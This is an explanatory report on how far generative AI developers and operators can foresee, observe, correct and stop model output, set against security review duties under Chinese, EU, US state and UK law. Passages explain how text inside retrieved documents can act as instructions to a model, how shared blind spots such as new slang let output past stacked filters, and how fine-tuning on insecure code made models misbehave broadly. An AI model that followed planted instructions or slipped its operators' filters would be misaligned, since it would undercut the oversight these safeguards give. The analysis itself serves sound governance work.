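# Whether developers can control generative AI well enough to meet legal security review duties

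## How a generative AI service works and where its operator can control it

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, sound, code or actions in response to an input. Several legal systems, China's most directly, require providers to assess a service before release, check its output, correct its faults and report incidents. This report calls these duties security review. They rest on the assumption that somebody can predict what the software will do, see what it is doing, and change or halt it when it goes wrong. How far that is true is in dispute, and it depends partly on the company in question, because the company that sells a service is often not the one that trained the underlying model.

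A generative model is a trained program. Its developer is whoever trains it or substantially modifies it, and the operator is whoever offers users a service built on it. A "provider" under Chinese law may or may not be the developer. The model is only one part of the service. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

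### One request, from question to log

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces one query through an assistant at an Indian insurer. A claims officer asks whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a domestic water heater) and what the status of claim 4471 is. Services differ in detail but share most of the steps.

The question first goes to an input filter. A filter is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. The input filter might check for banned topics, abuse, personal data or known tricks for manipulating the model.

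If the question passes, the service assembles the text that the model will receive. The system prompt comes first and contains the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user input. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, describes it as a way to define the model's "tone, rules, or operational context". An insurer might use it to instruct the model to discuss only insurance and never to promise a payment. The service then adds the conversation so far and, in this case, passages from the insurer's policy documents and claims notes.

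The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that it has no separate channel for instructions, so the operator's rules, the officer's question and a note that a stranger sent in with a claim are all the same kind of input. A system prompt therefore influences the answer but doesn't bind it, and a sentence in a claims note can also work as an instruction.

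The model then generates an answer, and an output filter checks it, perhaps by comparing it with the passages from the policy. The officer reads the answer and writes "not covered" on the file. The service also logs the question, the documents it used, the answer and, ideally, the model version. If the policyholder complains in six months, the insurer will have to rely on this log.

The path changes when the model is an agent, which uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or visiting websites. Its output may then be a command that updates the claim record or sends a letter, and a check after the command runs is too late to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that some developers now make users confirm an agent's plan before it acts.

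### Behaviour that nobody wrote

When an ordinary program produces a wrong output, a programmer can look for the line of code that caused it and rewrite that line. A generative model has no such line because its behavior is determined by its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections inside it. Developers train the model by showing it examples, measuring its errors and letting an algorithm adjust the weights.

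Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on selected material, or by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favour answers that score well. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

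A developer shapes behaviour through examples and scores, and the effect can spread beyond the behaviour the developer meant to change. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models further to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. The experiments show that a model's weights don't keep subjects separate, so a developer who corrects one fault has to test for others. They don't show that every correction will cause new faults, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad material.

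### Why the same request can yield different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, an adjustable setting. The software then samples the next token, making what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the first token practically every time.

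In practice, setting the temperature to zero usually doesn't make a model repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

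The answers vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The test covered one prompt on one model, but the result is good evidence that they had found the cause.

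*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such noise across several models and types of chip. The noise significantly affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. It therefore probably won't undo a refusal when a model is nearly certain to refuse, but it could change the outcome when the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply.

Whoever runs the model can therefore switch off some of the variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running models. SGLang can also repeat a random draw exactly if the user supplies the same starting number. This helps an operator reproduce a fault from its log.

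However, knowing that a model always answers one question in the same way does not reveal how it will answer a question nobody has asked yet. Nobody can inspect the answers in advance either, because the model computes each one only when a request arrives, and the possible answers are too many to write out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of just 100 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Most of these are gibberish that a model would practically never produce, but the rest are still far too many to read. The range of possible inputs is just as open. Tests before release only sample these inputs and outputs, and Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that such tests "cannot enumerate what the system can do". Agents are even harder to predict, because their behaviour also depends on the websites, files and people they encounter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*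 (2026) calls their behaviour difficult to predict from tests before release alone.

### Four abilities

Technical control consists of four abilities, and security review requires distinguishing between them because a company can have one without the others.

Foreseeing a service's output means knowing before release what kinds of output it will produce and under what conditions. Knowledge of the training data helps, but developers usually don't disclose it. Testing also helps, and anyone with access to the model can do it, though a tester who has the weights can also examine the model's internal computations. Because this foresight is statistical, it can support a claim that a service rarely gives instructions for making explosives, but it can hardly ever support a claim that the service never will.

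Observing a service means knowing what it is doing while it runs. Bengio and colleagues list the places where a developer or operator can look: the hardware, the users' inputs, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some systems write out before they answer, and the outputs. Logs keep a record of what passed through these points. An operator can see the inputs and outputs of its service, but it can see the internal computations only if it also runs the model.

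Correcting a service means changing it so that a fault does not recur. The easiest way is to reword the system prompt or adjust a filter, which an operator can do in any arrangement and which leaves the model unchanged. Further training changes the model's weights, so the operator must either have the weights or use an interface through which their holder allows training. The most thorough correction is to remove material from the training data and retrain the model, which requires the original data, the training method and a great deal of computing power.

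Stopping means preventing an output or ending an activity, from a single answer to a whole service. An output filter can block one reply. By controlling access, an operator can suspend one user, and a company that rents out a model can cut off one customer. A company can also shut down the service for everyone, but only on machines it controls.

Some of these abilities depend on others. An operator cannot correct a fault it has not observed, and an output filter stops only what it detects in time. But an operator can easily have one ability without another. For example, a company may be able to switch off its chatbot but unable to predict what it will say.

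### Three arrangements

A company that develops a model and runs it on its own servers has more of the four abilities than anyone else. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a company can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The company also holds the training data and the weights, so lack of access to the weights cannot explain a failure to correct a fault.

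Many operators instead rent access to a model on the developer's servers, sending each request over an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program uses another. The chatbots of retailers, hospitals and local councils in Sotiropoulos's guide work this way. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the renting operator controls the prompt, the other material it sends along and the filters around the API call, but not the weights, the training data, the updates to the model or what the developer logs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a cloud company may put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it. An operator that assesses its service in March could therefore be running a different model in May without having changed anything itself.

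In the third arrangement, the operator downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter, and runs it on machines it controls. The operator can observe the model's internal computations, train it further and turn on repeatable outputs, and no outside company can suddenly replace the model. But the operator has nobody to fix the model for it, and it cannot rebuild the model from the weights alone. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that changing the original mixture of data requires materials and training recipes that the developer may never have released. The developer cannot track the copies or recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the platforms that distribute models and the operators downstream must then monitor usage and check customers' identity.

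With the developers who supply the second and third kinds of operator included, the abilities fall out like this:

| Party | Foresee | Observe | Correct | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | In part | Yes | Yes, down to the training data | Yes |
| Operator renting a model | In part, from outside tests | Inputs and outputs of its own service | Prompt and filters; further training if the interface allows it | Its own service |
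| Developer renting the model out | In part | Traffic through its interface | The model, but not the operator's filters | Any customer's access, or the model |
| Operator running an open-weight model | In part, usually without the training data | Yes, within its own service | Prompt, filters and weights, but usually no rebuilding | Its own copy |
| Developer of that open-weight model | In part, before release | No | Only by offering a new version | No |

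The same company or model can fall in more than one row. Alibaba released the weights of its model Qwen3-32B for anyone to use. It also sells customers further training and dedicated hosting of that model on its own cloud, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) documents. Two operators can therefore offer users much the same chatbot but belong in different rows.

The law could deal with this by assigning duties to whoever controls a model's weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers that test for companies that modify other developers' models. Those who control the weights may be better able to reduce the risk, and regulators can identify them fairly easily. When a company modifies a model through an API, the original developer is presumably better placed to reduce the risk. However, the test could seem to penalise open-source models unfairly.

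Whether a party can meet a legal duty depends on which of the four abilities the duty requires and whether the party has them. A duty to report known incidents requires little more than observation. An operator cannot meet a duty to retrain a model after a fault if its supplier offers no way to train the model. A duty to ensure that a forbidden sentence never reaches a user requires either complete foresight, which no party in the table has, or a filter that catches every such sentence in time.

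## What the law means by security review

How much control a company needs to comply depends on how the law words its duty. A company breaches a result duty whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however careful it was. A ban on ever showing a user bomb-making instructions would be a result duty. If the law requires effective measures against such instructions, it creates an effort duty, and a company with good filters complies even if one answer gets past them. A procedural duty requires specific steps, such as testing the model for such answers and sending a regulator the results.

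Statutes rarely name these categories, and a single article often mixes them. The verbs are the best guide to which category applies, though a court may read them more strictly or leniently than they look.

### China's Interim Measures

China's main text is a regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation.

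Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. If the insurer in the earlier example were Chinese, the Measures would cover a chatbot for its policyholders but not a claims assistant used only by staff. Under Article 22, anyone who uses the technology to offer such services, including through an API, is a provider. A developer that sells access to a model and an operator that builds a chatbot on it can therefore both be providers, and the Measures don't divide the duties between them.

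Article 4 bans content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, obscenity, and false and harmful information, and makes no exception for providers that took care to prevent it. For discrimination and accuracy, it requires only "effective measures". Under the plain wording, a provider is in breach if its chatbot produces a separatist slogan, but probably not if the chatbot gets a shop's opening hours wrong and the provider has worked on accuracy.

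Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". By contrast, Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, which covers ordinary web forums, obliges a network operator that discovers unlawful posts by its users to stop their transmission, delete them, keep records and report the matter. The forum's duty to remove a post starts when it discovers the post. A chatbot's provider is responsible even before it discovers unlawful content, because Article 9 treats the provider as the author, although nobody at the company wrote the content or read it before the user did.

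As worded, Article 9 creates a result duty. However, it imposes this responsibility "in accordance with law", so other statutes govern whether a regulator or claimant must also show fault. Article 9 alone therefore doesn't determine whether a careful provider is liable for one bad answer.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping its generation and transmission and removing it. The provider must also make corrections through measures such as "model optimization training", and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report to the authorities.

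The duty to report is procedural. The duties to stop and correct are closer to duties of effort, because the article requires measures and gives examples of them. It introduces those examples with "such as", which matters a great deal to an operator that rents its model. If retraining is only one example of a correction, the operator can comply by changing its filter or system prompt, but if a correction has to reach the model itself, the operator depends on its supplier. The text better supports the first reading, since it never makes retraining compulsory.

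Article 14 also has a gap, because a provider that does not look for faults may never discover them. Article 15 partly closes this gap by requiring a complaints channel, through which outsiders can report faults to the provider.

Article 17 requires a security assessment for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that the Measures don't define. Providers of these services must carry out the assessment under other state rules, file details of their algorithms with the authorities, and update or cancel the filing as needed. The earlier draft had required an assessment from every provider of a public service (Library of Congress, 2023). The duty is procedural, because the Measures themselves set no standard that a service must meet to pass.

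Article 19 also requires providers to help inspectors and, on request, to explain the sources and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. An operator that rents its model may not have this information.

Article 21 leaves most penalties to other statutes. Where those statutes set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the fault or the circumstances are serious. So even a breach of a result duty may lead first to an order to fix the problem.

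### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

One of the statutes behind Article 21 is the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes the law's first revision, a 14-article amendment in force since 1 January 2026. The amendment raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI.

That new article, Article 20, commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision", according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). It places no duty on companies, so it adds no statutory duty to control a model's output.

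The binding duties are in other articles, and most of them concern attacks on networks. Article 23 requires operators to guard against viruses and intrusions and to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months. Those logs record the network's status and security incidents, so they needn't include what a chatbot told a user. Article 27 requires an emergency plan. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its product to act immediately, inform users and report the problem. A leak of users' conversations clearly triggers this duty. It is less clear whether a model's tendency to produce forbidden text counts as a defect, though "other risks" could be read to include it.

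Article 49, the rule for forums, is the important provision for content. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, 方 (Fang Yu) calls the Cybersecurity Law the most basic statute on online content and the main legal basis for the regulations beneath it. He describes a chain in which users must not publish certain content, platforms monitor in real time, and regulators step in. He adds that the 2025 amendment increased platforms' liability for failing to monitor.

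Fines for neglecting the duties in Articles 23 and 27 start at 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. They can reach 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, when the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its primary functions, and a single offensive answer is far less serious than that.

According to Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site, the amendment's new Article 73 also applies the Administrative Penalty Law's grounds for lighter, reduced or no punishment to breaches of the Cybersecurity Law. Since 2021 the Administrative Penalty Law has generally exempted from punishment any party that can prove it wasn't at fault. When a regulator considers a fine, a result duty can therefore work more like an effort duty, except that the company has to prove it took care. Article 73 doesn't protect the company from civil claims by people it harmed.

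### A recommended standard with a practical hold

The Measures don't explain what a good assessment looks like. The most detailed explanation is in a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued in April 2025 and in effect since 1 November 2025. The T in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. Articles 11 and 24 of the Cybersecurity Law require companies to follow the mandatory requirements of national standards, so they don't by themselves make this one compulsory.

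The standard probably matters more in practice than its status suggests. Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) is aimed mainly at the same services that fall under Article 17, and is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. A provider that ignores it has to convince the authorities in some other way that its service is ready.

The standard has three main parts. The first requires providers to sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, filter all the data before use, and train and examine the people who label it. The second covers the model's training, outputs, monitoring and updates. The third covers the service around the model, including disclosure to users, complaints and backups. One appendix lists 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic discrimination, trade secret violations and useless advice to hospitals, and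 another describes how to test for them.

A provider needs all four abilities to meet these requirements. It must estimate in advance how the model will answer, continuously monitor inputs for attacks, correct faults through further training, and suspend users who repeatedly enter unlawful material. It must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It must also reassess the model after an important update, which makes this one of the few texts that expressly cover continuous control, meaning control that lasts as the model changes.

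The standard requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks, so a provider can meet its duty of result even if some answers fail. The model must also refuse questions that are clearly extreme or clearly solicit unlawful material, and answer all others. A provider therefore can't comply by blocking every sensitive topic, because the model has to distinguish, for example, a question about ethnic customs from an incitement to ethnic hatred.

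The standard addresses almost every clause to the "service provider" and has no lighter requirements for a company that rents its model from a supplier. Such a company can hire monitors and filter inputs, but it depends on its supplier to meet the clauses on training data and further training. The standard does have special rules for models that run on a user's own device, requiring a security module that checks outputs, keeps logs and receives updates whenever the device is online.

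The drafting group included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek as well as state bodies. This is some evidence that large developers considered the requirements achievable, though not that they all meet them. In CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the editors doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

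### Companions and agents

A further regulation has covered AI companions since 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's article-by-article summary, the regulation applies to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. It does not cover customer service, work assistants, or education and research tools. The Interim Measures continue to apply alongside it.

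Its Article 8 contains bans worded as results. Providers may not generate content that encourages self-harm or the political and obscene content that the Interim Measures also ban. Nor may they pander excessively to users or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. The bans on pandering and manipulation are harder to check than a ban on certain words, because one friendly message looks harmless and a user's dependency may develop over months. Latham & Watkins reads the article as requiring, in practice, measures to avoid such content, such as output filters and checks on training data. That reading, which is a law firm's advice rather than a ruling, turns the duty to achieve a result back into a duty to make an effort.

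The procedural duties are more definite. A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace administration before launch, after major technical changes, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Before listing an app, app stores must check that its provider has done this.

While the service is running, the provider must recognise users in extreme distress. If it detects a threat to life, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If it discovers a major safety risk in the service, it must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. The regulation's own fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, with the upper half for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm.

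China's standards authority approved a project on 1 July 2026 for a mandatory standard on the security of agents offered to the public, according to SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2026). China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre lead the drafting, and the CAC supervises it. The official plan, posted by the Xinjiang Administration for Market Regulation, allows 18 months, so the standard should be finished around the start of 2028 if the drafters keep to schedule. Until then, China has no mandatory standard for agent security. Once the standard takes effect, Articles 11 and 24 of the Cybersecurity Law will give it legal force that the recommended standard for chatbots lacks.

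According to the news report *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), China is planning a mandatory security standard for AI agents because the danger has spread from what a system writes to what it does, such as misusing tools, exceeding its permissions or departing from the user's intention. The drafters intend to turn general red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could then use to decide which products may enter the market. *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (MLex, 2026) reports that a separate draft covers how agents interact with each other and with external tools.

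For now, agents fall under general law and guidance. In May 2026, three Chinese ministries and agencies issued a policy that comes unusually close to regulating technical control directly. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the policy requires developers to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. This is a duty of effort, since a developer can improve an ability without perfecting it. In September the government added version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes as a set of principles. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the government also promises broader AI legislation and specific rules for agents, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the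 digital identity rulebook*.

Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* quotes Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, as warning that the opacity of deep learning makes faults hard to identify and correct. The CAC also enforces an article that requires providers to correct these faults.

### The European Union

The closest equivalent to a security review duty in the EU's AI Act falls on the developer. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities and reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Whoever places the model on the market must comply, so a shop that only rents it for a chatbot has no duty under Article 55.

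Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to document the tests. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware. Testing and reporting are procedural duties. Mitigation is a duty of effort, because the article doesn't state how much risk may remain. The verb "ensure" suggests that the cybersecurity duty requires a result, but "adequate" means the protection only has to be reasonable. None of these duties depends on whether the model ever produces a particular unlawful sentence.

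The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show they comply with the Act. They write a framework for managing risk and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. Before releasing a model, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on it. The chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

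If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. This commitment depends on the developer still being able to stop the model, which it can't fully do once the weights are public.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

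The Digital Services Act also covers generative AI built into online platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess systemic risks every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors. The assessment must cover any chatbot or image generator built into the service. The companies must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks and pay for an annual independent audit. The assessment and audit duties require companies to follow procedures, and the mitigation duty expressly requires an effort.

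### American states and the United Kingdom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, targets catastrophic risks, including a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

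A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties are procedural and, unusually, the company writes much of the standard that binds it. A developer that promises little in its framework has fewer commitments it could breach, although outsiders can read the framework and see this.

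New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design but a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents: 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can show that a developer hasn't done what it promised, but it doesn't give the developer any new way to control the model.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates content on services where users encounter material from other users, on search services, and on services that publish pornography. If someone posts an unlawful AI-generated image on a social network, the network has the same duties as it would for a photograph. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. But the Act as passed did not cover a chatbot that talks privately to one user, searches nothing and produces no pornography. The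 government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

The Act requires providers of user-to-user services to take "proportionate" measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, and to remove any illegal content swiftly once they know of it. They must also assess the risk of such content appearing. These duties concern a provider's efforts and procedures, so a provider with adequate systems doesn't breach the Act merely because one unlawful image appears. This is the main difference from the wording of China's Article 9.

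### One word, several dangers

Most of these laws address either unlawful content (the Chinese Measures, the Online Safety Act and much of the Digital Services Act) or rare, severe harm (Article 55 and the American laws). An ordinary costly mistake, such as an insurer's AI assistant wrongly telling a claims officer that a burst geyser isn't covered, can fall outside all of them, leaving only insurance, consumer or contract law to deal with it.

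The meaning of "security" also varies between texts. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. CSET mostly translates it as "safety" in the chatbot standard, because the standard deals with accidents and unforeseen problems more than sabotage, although its official English title uses "security". In the EU Code, safety measures limit what the model does, and security measures protect it from theft and tampering. Article 37 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires a "national security review", but this covers purchases by operators of critical infrastructure, not a chatbot's answers. A company can therefore pass a strict security check on its servers and still know little about what its model will write.

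The last column of the table lists which of the four abilities each duty presupposes.

| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies | Kind of duty | Abilities it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures, Articles 4 and 9: produce no banned content and answer as its producer | Providers of public services | Throughout operation | Result, on the wording | Foresee, observe and stop, for every output |
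| China, Interim Measures, Article 14: stop, correct and report illegal content | The same | On discovery | Effort; procedure for reporting | Observe, correct, stop |
| China, Interim Measures, Article 17: security assessment and filing | Providers whose services can influence opinion or mobilise people | For filing, with updates when details change | Procedure | Foresee, in part |
| China, Cybersecurity Law, Article 24: remedy and report security defects | Providers of network products and services | On discovery | Effort; procedure for reporting | Observe, correct |
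| China, Cybersecurity Law, Article 49: stop and report unlawful user content | Network operators | On discovery | Result once discovered; procedure for reporting | Observe, stop |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025: data, model and service requirements | Service providers; recommended only | From training through operation, with reassessment after important updates | Mostly effort and procedure; one result measured as a rate | All four |
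| China, rules on human-like services: banned content and conduct | Providers of AI companions | Throughout operation | Result, on the wording | All four |
| China, rules on human-like services: safety assessment | The same | Before launch, after major changes and at set user numbers | Procedure | Foresee, observe |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55: test, mitigate, report and protect | Developers of models with systemic risk | Before and after release | Effort; procedure for tests and reports | Foresee, observe, correct |
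| EU, Code of Practice: accept only risks within stated limits | Developers that sign | Throughout the model's life | Mostly procedure; effort for mitigation | All four |
| EU, Digital Services Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Every year and before critical new features | Procedure, then effort | Foresee, observe, correct |
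| California, SB 53: publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Mainly large frontier developers | At release and after incidents | Procedure | Foresee and observe, in part |
| New York, RAISE Act: similar duties with a 72-hour deadline | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | Procedure | Foresee and observe, in part |
| Illinois, SB 315: independent audit | Developers within its scope | Every year from 2028 | Procedure | Observe, through records |
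| UK, Online Safety Act: limit and remove illegal content | User-to-user services; search services have similar duties | Throughout operation; takedown on awareness | Effort; procedure for risk assessment | Foresee in part, observe, stop |

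## The view that operators have enough control to answer for results

People who defend the producer rule in Article 9 of China's Interim Measures claim that the law can fairly hold a provider responsible for unlawful output because the provider controls enough of what leads to it. They don't have to claim that the provider can prevent all such output.

Chinese regulators act on this view. In June 2025 the Shanghai cyberspace administration summoned the operators of Zhumengdao and other AI chat apps because their virtual characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq's review of the year's rules and enforcement, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A Shanghai court has also found that an AI service's outputs were controllable.

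The legal scholar Zhou Hui (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes the technical case for this view in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, an article on how AI platforms, the companies that build general-purpose models and offer them to others, manage the risks of those models. He argues that the platforms' ability to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate potential risks" is vital. They design, train and deploy the models, so they can find a defect at its source and respond faster than a regulator could. Applications built on a model inherit its flaws, so repairing the model can help all of them.

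Companies tell their customers much the same. Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes its platform as "trustworthy, controllable and compliant" in its white paper *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), and claims strict control over what its Doubao models generate. A seller's description of its own product is weak evidence that the controls work, but a company that advertises control will find it harder to tell a regulator later that nobody could have controlled the model.

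### The operator's choices

An operator chooses the model, writes the system prompt, sets the filters and decides who may use the service. Each choice changes how often the service produces forbidden text. Suppose a company launches a role-play app for teenagers, picks a model that rarely refuses a request and instructs its characters to flirt. The company can't predict which conversation will turn obscene, but its choices have made it likely that some will. It could have chosen a stricter model, admitted only adults or decided not to launch.

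The argument depends on two premises. The first is that these choices largely determine the risk, and the second is that whoever chooses a risk and profits from it should answer for the result, even if they didn't choose the particular sentence. A newspaper answers for a freelancer's article because it decided to print the article. A chatbot's operator likewise decided to publish the chatbot's output without reading it.

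The best reply is that an editor can read an article before publishing it, whereas an operator can only change how likely a bad output is. This is a good objection to punishing a company as if it had written the output itself, but a weaker objection to making it pay for the damage, because an operator that expects one conversation in 100,000 to go wrong and launches anyway has accepted that risk.

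Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), an article on users' duties of care, that users also exercise control through their instructions, the settings they adjust and the situations in which they use a model. If a user spends an hour tricking a chatbot into writing a defamatory statement and then posts it, the operator's choices are only part of the cause of the harm.

Legal scholars also dispute the label "producer". Writing about copyright in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), Xiong Qi argues that a generative AI platform is still a network service provider under existing law. He would keep the rule that a platform must act once it receives a valid notice of infringement, and would extend its duties to changing the model's parameters only where a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content. The platform can foresee the result in those cases, so his proposal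 ties responsibility to demonstrated ability.

Yang Xianbin takes a middle position in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024). He regards the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, with a duty to review. He argues that a provider that breaches this duty should in principle bear only supplementary liability, meaning that it is liable only after whoever is primarily responsible. If the provider knew or should have known of the infringement, however, it should be jointly liable.

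### Adding up imperfect safeguards

No single safeguard has to be very reliable if several stand between a dangerous request and a harmful answer. Volcano Engine describes a long series of them. It screens training data with rules it revises every week. It trains its models to give set replies to the most serious forbidden questions and has an internal team attack the models. After a final check, it releases a model gradually, with a plan to restore the previous version if needed. It also sells a firewall that checks inputs for manipulation and outputs for harmful content.

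Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of unlawful answers. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Out of 10,000 unlawful answers, ten reach a user. But if every check misses the same 1,000 answers, all 1,000 reach a user, and the combined miss rate is 10%, the same as for a single check.

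A small weakness shared by all the checks is enough to make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 answers use new slang that none of the checks recognises. Each check also misses about 5.3% of the other 9,500, which is another 500, but these errors are independent. Each check still misses 10% of all the answers, but together they let through about 501 instead of ten. A fourth check with the same weakness would stop only about one more.

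An operator that tests its checks one at a time can't tell these situations apart. What matters is how often the second check fails on the answers that the first has already missed:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

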